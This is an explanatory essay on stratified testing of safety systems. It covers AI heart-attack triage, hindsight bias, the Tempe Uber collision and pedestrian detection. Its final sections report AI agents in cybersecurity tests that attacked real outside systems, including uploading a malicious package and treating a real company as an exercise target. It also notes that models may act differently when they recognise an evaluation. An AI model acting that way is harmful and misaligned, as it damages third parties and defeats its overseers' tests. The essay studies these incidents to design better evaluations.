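The Korean results show how much the threshold matters. The table compares the AI with the HEART score, which doctors calculate from the patient's history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin.

| Rule | Heart attacks missed, of 1,586 | Patients without a heart attack but not cleared, of 6,907 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, cautious threshold | 6 (0.4%) | 6,216 (90%) |
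| HEART score, low-risk threshold | about 47 (3%) | about 3,850 (56%) |
| AI, strict threshold | 460 (29%) | 738 (11%) |

At the cautious threshold, the AI comes close to sending everyone for further tests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed heart attack. If that number is k, a simple score is:

score = heart attacks caught − false alarms / k

Statisticians divide this by the number of patients and call it net benefit. Without an AI check, the net benefit is zero. Under the guideline mentioned earlier, doctors should consider a heart test when the risk reaches 2%. That means accepting 49 unnecessary tests for each useful one, so k is 49. The next table applies this value, and a much higher one, to the Californian group.

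| System | Score if k = 49 | Score if k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends everyone | −1,882 | 56 |
| 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | −63 | 131 |
| 70% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 89 | 108 |

With a k of 49, the system with 90% sensitivity is worse than no check at all. Compared with the 70% system, it catches about 31 more heart attacks but raises 8,986 more false alarms, or about 288 for each additional heart attack. The average of 71 in the earlier table doesn't show this.

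The right k depends on what happens after an alarm. An ECG takes a few minutes and does no harm, so a k of several hundred may be reasonable. Catheterisation is expensive and carries risks, so k should be much lower if an alarm leads straight to it.

Misses and false alarms also affect different people. The patient suffers most from a miss. A false alarm takes up the patient's time and causes worry, but someone also has to pay for the visit, and other patients wait longer. *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score* notes that needless admissions waste money, while mistaken discharges are associated with more deaths and legal liability. The developer of a public chatbot may face a lawsuit over a missed heart attack but pays nothing for an unnecessary hospital visit, so it has a reason to make the system too cautious. An insurer may have the opposite incentive, so neither should choose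 k alone, as with harm weights.

### Setting reference answers without hindsight

Experts who know the outcome tend to find a mistake obvious. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains that they overestimate how likely the correct diagnosis was at the time.

*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners. The doctors judged the care in four written cases, each randomly assigned a good outcome, a bad outcome or no stated outcome. The table shows how many considered the care adequate.

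| Case | Quality of care, as set by the researchers | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Injury | Below average | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 24% | 8% | 5% |

Doctors who learned that a patient with chest pain had done badly put the chance of a bad outcome at 62%, compared with 49% among those not told the outcome and 38% among those told of a good one. In a headache case with excellent care, learning the outcome made no difference.

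*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports a similar effect among 62 supervisors of trainee doctors. They rated the same decisions an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. A score of 5 or below meant insufficient performance.

Hindsight can distort the reference answers for mimics too. An expert who knows that a breathless woman had only a chest infection may consider an ECG unnecessary, and the evaluator would then wrongly count the system's advice as a false alarm. The following procedure avoids most of the problem:

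1. Give the experts only the facts that the system can obtain, including any scripted answers.
2. Mix heart attacks with mimics, and do not reveal how many there are of each. Experts who know that every case is a missed heart attack will recommend an ECG every time.
3. Have each expert write down every acceptable action before talking to the others.
4. Let them discuss their disagreements, but keep the original ratings.
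5. Put cases on which they still disagree in a separate group.

This is stricter than the usual review of patient files. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, two doctors independently read each record in time order, starting with what was known at admission. Reading in order helps, but reviewers still learn the outcome before giving their final rating.

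Step 3 allows a range of actions because several answers may be equally safe. For the 80-year-old woman, the experts might accept calling an ambulance or having someone drive her to the emergency department immediately. For the mimic whose breathlessness has not changed in two years, they might accept a routine appointment or staying at home with clear instructions about when to seek help. If they accept both emergency care and a same-day appointment for a case, neither answer counts as a miss or a false alarm.

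### How far reviewers agree

Even careful reviewers often disagree about which diagnoses doctors have missed. Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021), in *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, had two general practitioners independently review each of 2,064 consultations at 21 English practices. The reviewers classified each consultation as no new diagnosis, an accurate new diagnosis or a missed opportunity. They agreed on 79.4% of consultations, with a kappa of 0.63, which was better agreement than in most comparable studies.

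Most of that agreement concerned consultations in which nothing had gone wrong. At least one reviewer saw a missed opportunity in 207 consultations, but both did in only 35 of them (17%). That share fell from 20% in the first half of the reviews to 13% in the second, so practice did not help. Kappa is about 0.25 if we count only whether each reviewer saw a missed opportunity.

The reviewers then discussed the disputed consultations. Afterwards, at least one of them still saw a missed opportunity in 105 consultations, and both did in 89. Discussion may have corrected oversights, or one reviewer may simply have persuaded the other, so an evaluator should keep the original ratings.

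A structured questionnaire does not remove the problem. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* tested one on 389 patient records that others had already reviewed. It identified 71% of the known errors and correctly cleared 90% of the other records. An expert panel cannot guarantee the right answer either. In *Design of a study on suboptimal cognitive acts in the diagnostic process*, experts agreed on the best way to investigate breathlessness, but the paper warns against treating the result as a gold standard because no objective criteria exist.

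Doctors may agree more readily on what a patient needs next than on whether a colleague made a mistake. When experts disagree, an evaluator can easily check how much this changes the system's score by rescoring it against each expert's original answers. If the miss rate is 12% by one expert's answers and 24% by another's, the evaluator should report both.

### Scoring the action

A system can name the disease, include it in a list of possibilities or recommend the action that would reveal it. These are separate achievements, as four possible answers to the 80-year-old woman show:

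| Answer | Names a heart attack as the likely cause | Lists it as possible | Recommends the right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably a chest infection, so see your doctor this week | No | No | No |
| Probably a chest infection, possibly your heart, so rest and see how you feel | No | Yes | No |
| Probably a heart attack, so see your doctor tomorrow | Yes | Yes | No |
| The cause is unclear, but you need an ECG now, so call an ambulance | No | No | Yes |

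The advice decides the score, so only the last answer is correct. The same rule applies to mimics. A system that mentions a heart attack as an unlikely possibility but correctly recommends a routine appointment has not raised a false alarm. The evaluator can report naming and listing separately, because they help explain the system's mistakes.

### Reporting results by stratum

The table below shows misses and false alarms for each stratum. The numbers are invented and extend the running example, with one mimic for each heart attack.

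| Patient | Heart attacks missed | 95% interval | False alarms on mimics | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75, chest pain | 4 of 200 (2%) | 1% to 5% | 40 of 200 (20%) | 15% to 26% |
| 75 or over, chest pain | 2 of 100 (2%) | 1% to 7% | 45 of 100 (45%) | 36% to 55% |
| Under 75, no chest pain | 11 of 60 (18%) | 11% to 30% | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5% to 20% |
| 75 or over, no chest pain | 9 of 40 (23%) | 12% to 38% | 14 of 40 (35%) | 22% to 50% |
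| Weighted average | 6% | 4% to 8% | 20% | 16% to 24% |

The average miss rate weights each stratum by its share of heart attacks, here 60%, 18%, 12% and 10% from top to bottom. The average false alarm rate weights each stratum by its share of harmless cases, here 45%, 8%, 35% and 12%.

The averages of 6% and 20% describe none of the four groups well. The system rarely misses an older patient with chest pain, but it sends almost half of the mimics in that group to hospital. For younger patients without pain, the main error is missing real cases, and a lower threshold for raising an alarm might help. The system makes both errors with older patients without pain. For them, changing the threshold would only exchange one error for the other, so the developer needs to make the system better at telling real cases from mimics.

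### The worst stratum

Some evaluators also report the result for the worst stratum, although a small stratum can look worst by chance. In the table, patients aged 75 or over without pain have the highest miss rate, but the intervals for the two groups without pain overlap so much that their true order could easily be reversed.

As in a search for hidden subgroups, luck affects the worst stratum's result more when there are more strata. Suppose a system misses exactly 5% of heart attacks in each of eight strata. With 20 cases in each, the worst stratum's observed miss rate will average about 13%. With 200 cases in each, it will average about 7%.

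An evaluator should therefore give the number of cases and the interval with any worst-stratum result, then test that stratum again on new cases. The second result is a fairer estimate because the evaluator did not use the new cases to pick the stratum. The evaluator should also name the stratum with the highest false alarm rate, which is a different stratum in the table.

### What an AI-read ECG shows about sex and age

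Lee and colleagues compared their AI's results across groups of patients. The AI separated heart attacks from other cases equally well in women and men, but less well in patients aged 65 and over. The finding on sex is less certain than the size of the study suggests, because only 335 of the 1,586 heart attack patients were women. Separate comparisons by sex and age could also miss a weakness confined to older women. (The company that makes the software employs the first author.)

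At a threshold chosen to balance misses and false alarms, the AI recognised 92.5% of heart attacks with ST elevation but only 65.5% of those without. All six heart attacks that it missed at the cautious threshold lacked ST elevation.

*Sex-specific validation of an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram for early triage* (2026) directly compares women and men. A speaker from Sejong General Hospital in South Korea presented it at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in August 2026. CHA University's *ROMIAE 2 Trial*, a randomised trial of the Korean AI, is under way with a planned 4,670 patients. It admits only patients with chest pain and excludes anyone returning with the same symptoms within a week. It will therefore provide no evidence about heart attacks without chest pain, and it leaves out many patients whom a department has sent home by mistake.

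### Describing the mix of patients

Because of spectrum bias, readers can interpret a miss rate only if they know which patients the evaluator tested. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adapts STARD, a general checklist for reporting diagnostic test studies, to AI. Under the 2015 version of STARD, researchers should report how severe the disease was in patients who had it and which other conditions the remaining patients had.

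The severity of a disease can affect how often a test misses it. In an example from EQUATOR Network's *21a. Participants with the target condition*, an exercise test for narrowed heart arteries detected 39% of patients with one diseased artery, 58% of those with two and 77% of those with three.

A report that describes only severity would not show whether the test included patients like the 80-year-old woman, because her heart attack may be as severe as the 55-year-old man's even though her symptoms are different. An evaluator should also report how many heart attacks in each age group occurred without chest pain, and how many mimics had the same symptoms.

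## Applying the procedure to driving systems and AI agents

The procedure for heart attacks relies on a danger that can look harmless, records that later reveal a missed diagnosis, and some idea of how common each presentation is. An evaluator of automated cars or AI agents (systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own) can look for substitutes. The substitutes below are proposed by analogy, and crash investigators and AI developers have not tested them.

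| Element | Heart attack | Automated driving | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | Heart muscle is dying | A person is about to enter the car's path | The agent is about to harm a real outside system |
| Atypical presentation | Breathlessness without chest pain | A person pushing a bicycle, away from a crossing | A real system, after the agent has been told that everything is simulated |
| Later confirmation | Blood test, hospital admission | Collision, near miss, or a human taking over | Network records, or a complaint from the system's owner |
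| Frequency of the presentation | Disputed | Partly measurable from road data | Unknown |

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's automated driving division hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. In its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software had classified her. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away.

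| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating with unknown object | Not moving, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Not moving, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

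The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. According to the NTSB, the design also "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", although the software could have predicted her path from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

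In Harada and colleagues' scheme, the bicycle would be a chameleon feature because it suggests a cyclist riding with the traffic. The car detected her in time, much as a doctor may notice that a patient is breathless and still wrongly diagnose a chest infection. A test that checked only whether the sensors detect people would have missed the problem.

Her presentation was not rare either. Uber's operators, who sat in the cars to take over in an emergency, told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Yet a search of Uber's crash records would not have revealed the weakness. The company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and the car had not hit a person in any of them. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. An operator who brakes for a jaywalker prevents the collision that would have exposed the car's mistake, so a look-back search has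 to include take-overs and near misses. Uber's cars already had a tablet on which operators could mark a take-over as critical.

The misclassification does not fully explain the death. The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

### Test cases based on the collision

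To separate the effect of the bicycle from that of the location, testers could have the same woman cross with and without the bicycle, both at a crosswalk and away from one, while keeping the lighting and the car's speed the same. The mimics could include a cyclist riding in the next lane and a person waiting on the median with a bicycle. Emergency braking for either would be a false alarm.

In the Tempe crash, Uber's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake hard for hazards that did not exist. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 before.

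Uber also simulated the collision with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and avoided the crash. This is weak evidence that the software would avoid other pedestrians, because Uber had changed it in response to this case. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with its own emergency braking system, which Uber's system switched off in autonomous mode. Volvo tested 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle, and the car avoided her in 17. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and all 20 tests were versions of the same crossing, so they count as only one base case.

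### How ISO 21448 treats unknown hazards

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers such hazards, which arise without any malfunction because the specification is incomplete or the technology is not good enough. One of its examples is a car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it.

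As the software company Ansys explains, the standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and safe or unsafe. Developers try to discover unknown hazardous scenarios so they can test them directly. They cannot list those that remain, so they have to show that the car is sufficiently unlikely to meet one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the steps: developers set a criterion for acceptable remaining risk, show before release that the risk from unknown scenarios meets it, and then monitor cars on the road to check their estimate.

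ISO gives the example of a criterion derived from traffic statistics, such as one accident in a certain number of kilometres. If the criterion were at most one accident per million kilometres, then by the rule of three described earlier, 3 million kilometres without an accident would show with 95% confidence that the car meets it.

But this limit is an average, so a car can meet it and still be dangerous in one stratum. Suppose a wheelchair user enters the car's path once per million kilometres, and the car fails to stop one time in five. That adds only 0.2 accidents per million kilometres, well within the limit, and the car has a 55% chance of completing the 3 million kilometres without hitting a wheelchair user. To rule this out, a developer would need a separate limit for wheelchair users, which the standard's definition of a criterion is broad enough to allow.

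### Measuring scenario coverage

*SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all the conditions, behaviours and hazards that a system could meet where it is designed to operate. For simulated driving tests, *WM-Cov* (2026) measures coverage by dividing each feature of a scenario into bins and calculating the share of bins that contain at least one scenario. It does the same for selected pairs of features, because failures often arise from a combination of context and behaviour. The method is similar to counting the cells of a medical test set.

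Even complete coverage of pairs can leave out the Tempe collision. Consider a test with four scenarios:

| Where the person crosses | Pushing a bicycle | Light |
|---|---|---|
| At a crosswalk | No | Day |
| At a crosswalk | Yes | Night |
| Away from a crosswalk | No | Night |
| Away from a crosswalk | Yes | Day |

Every value and every pair of values appears in the scenarios, so both coverage measures are 100%. But no scenario includes a person pushing a bicycle outside a crosswalk at night. A bin also counts as covered once it contains one scenario, which is far too few to estimate a miss rate.

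Someone also has to choose the bins. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) notes that expert-defined tags cannot detect kinds of scenario they do not cover. It describes another method, which assumes one more category exists with a given probability and calculates how much data would be needed to include it. If a category accounts for 1 in 1,000 scenarios, a random sample needs about 3,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of containing it. This helps with planning, but someone still has to guess the probability.

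Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reported no established method for deciding how much test coverage is enough, and one warned that AI-generated critical scenarios can be unrealistic. *From Research to Practice* (2026) included only one study on the completeness of testing. Practitioners considered that study's approach highly relevant but found it hard to define a coverage target.

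### Pedestrians who share one label

Unlabelled subgroups are a problem in driving datasets as well as medical ones. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) note in *PMMA* that several widely used datasets, including KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset, do not distinguish pedestrians who use mobility aids from other pedestrians.

Liu and colleagues collected more than 28,000 images of pedestrians in nine categories and trained seven detection programs on them. They scored each program by average precision, which combines how many people the program finds with how many of its detections are correct. The program with the best overall score reached 72% for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44% for pedestrians without an aid and 9% for people with canes. Wheelchair users were among the easiest to recognise once the training data included them.

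The low score for canes is less alarming than it sounds, because the programs often confused cane users with other pedestrians. A car that brakes for both has not missed anyone, although it might misjudge how fast a cane user can cross. As in medicine, the score should depend on the action that follows. The dataset is also less varied than its size suggests, because graduate students played all the parts in one car park on one day, using three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes.

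*Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that identify a wheelchair's type so that vehicles can accommodate its user. The programs did well on clean images but worse under strong blur. The paper reports both the number of images (467) and the number of capture groups they came from (192), which helps readers judge how independent the images are.

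*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) used labels of body position to divide pedestrians into strata. It tested eight detection programs on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. At one confidence setting, the programs missed an average of 22%. The miss rate for people seen from the side was 3 percentage points higher than for those facing the car and 6 points higher than for those with their backs to it. People seen from the side are often crossing the road, so the average understates the miss rate for some of the people most at risk. The paper also cites earlier research in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults.

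These are miss rates for single camera images. A car's cameras capture a person in many successive images, and the car may also have radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), so a 22% miss rate does not mean it would hit 22% of pedestrians. The miss rate also depends on the confidence threshold. One program missed 7% of people at the lowest threshold and 61% at the highest.

Road collisions have so far provided little evidence about such groups. The NTSB has been investigating a collision in which a Waymo car hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The agency has not determined the cause, so the collision does not show that the car failed to recognise the student.

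### AI agents that treated real systems as part of an exercise

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model received a fictional scenario and instructions to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

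In these cases, the agent's instructions conflicted with evidence from its surroundings. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because the fictional target had the same name. A test set needs both kinds of case, because an agent can recognise that a system is real without recognising that it is off limits.

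The search for the incidents resembled a look-back analysis. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It later found a fourth among transcripts that the first search had overlooked, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity. A useful miss rate would divide the number of incidents by the number of runs in which a model met a real system that it had reason to think was simulated, since most of the 481 million runs probably never gave the model a chance to make this mistake.

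Anthropic writes that it had never tested an exercise with mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and no intended solution within its scope. A test set that contains the incidents would need strata defined by at least these features:

| Feature | Possible values | In the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| What the instructions say | Simulated, real, or nothing | Simulated |
| What the surroundings suggest | Simulated, mixed, or real | Mixed or real |
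| Permitted solution | Exists, or does not | Apparently none |
| Limits on which systems to attack | Stated, or not stated | Not stated |

These already make 36 combinations, so an evaluator might start with the ones where the instructions contradict the surroundings. Task length should vary too, because the runs in the incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

Anthropic's follow-up experiments worked much like matched pairs. The researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The researchers also showed each piece of evidence to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, and these copies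 more often judged that it came from a real system. A hospital could make a similar comparison by showing a second doctor the symptoms without the first doctor's diagnosis.

The mimics would be exercises that really are simulated and whose targets the agent may attack. An agent that stops in all of them is safe but useless. Developers who want to avoid this have a reason to tolerate some misses, as Uber did with its braking delay. Anthropic left certain tasks out of Mythos 5's training, including some that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish, partly because of weak evidence that these tasks made it lazier. It now considers the omission a mistake.

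### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Testers have no equivalent of a troponin test to show whether an agent misread its situation. Network records can prove that a system was real, but they can't show whether the model thought it was. Anthropic at first suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. The company later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model said, and that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. The reference answer should therefore specify an action, such as stopping to ask when a target might belong to an outsider.

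It is also hard to test whether an agent can tell a real system from a simulated one. An evaluator cannot let an agent attack a real company, so an agent that decides its surroundings are simulated will be correct. Medical vignettes avoid this problem because the right response to a heart attack is the same whether or not the patient exists. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 did so only when it had stated, correctly, that the surroundings were simulated. An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by telling the agent to respect certain limits even in a simulation, so that crossing them is wrong either way.

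The frequencies are also much less certain than in medicine. Estimates of how many women have heart attacks without chest pain differ by a factor of six, but Anthropic does not know how often the conditions in its recreated scenario arise in actual use. A harm rate of 31% would mean about 3 harmful runs per million if those conditions arose in 1 of every 100,000 runs, and 310 per million if they arose in 1 of every 1,000. The 31% is probably too high, because the program that ran the test tried to provoke harmful behaviour.

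Finally, an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a heart attack does not change because someone is testing for it. Anthropic warns that models may behave better when they know they are being evaluated. It also found that models seem more willing to take harmful actions when they conclude they are in a simulation. A test could therefore make an agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

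People also adapt to automated systems. The NTSB describes the Tempe operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a system that usually works. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Pedestrians might step into the road more readily once they expect automated cars to stop, which would make crossings away from a crosswalk more common than when the evaluator set the weights. Evaluators would need to measure those frequencies again after release, as part of the monitoring that ISO 21448 already requires.
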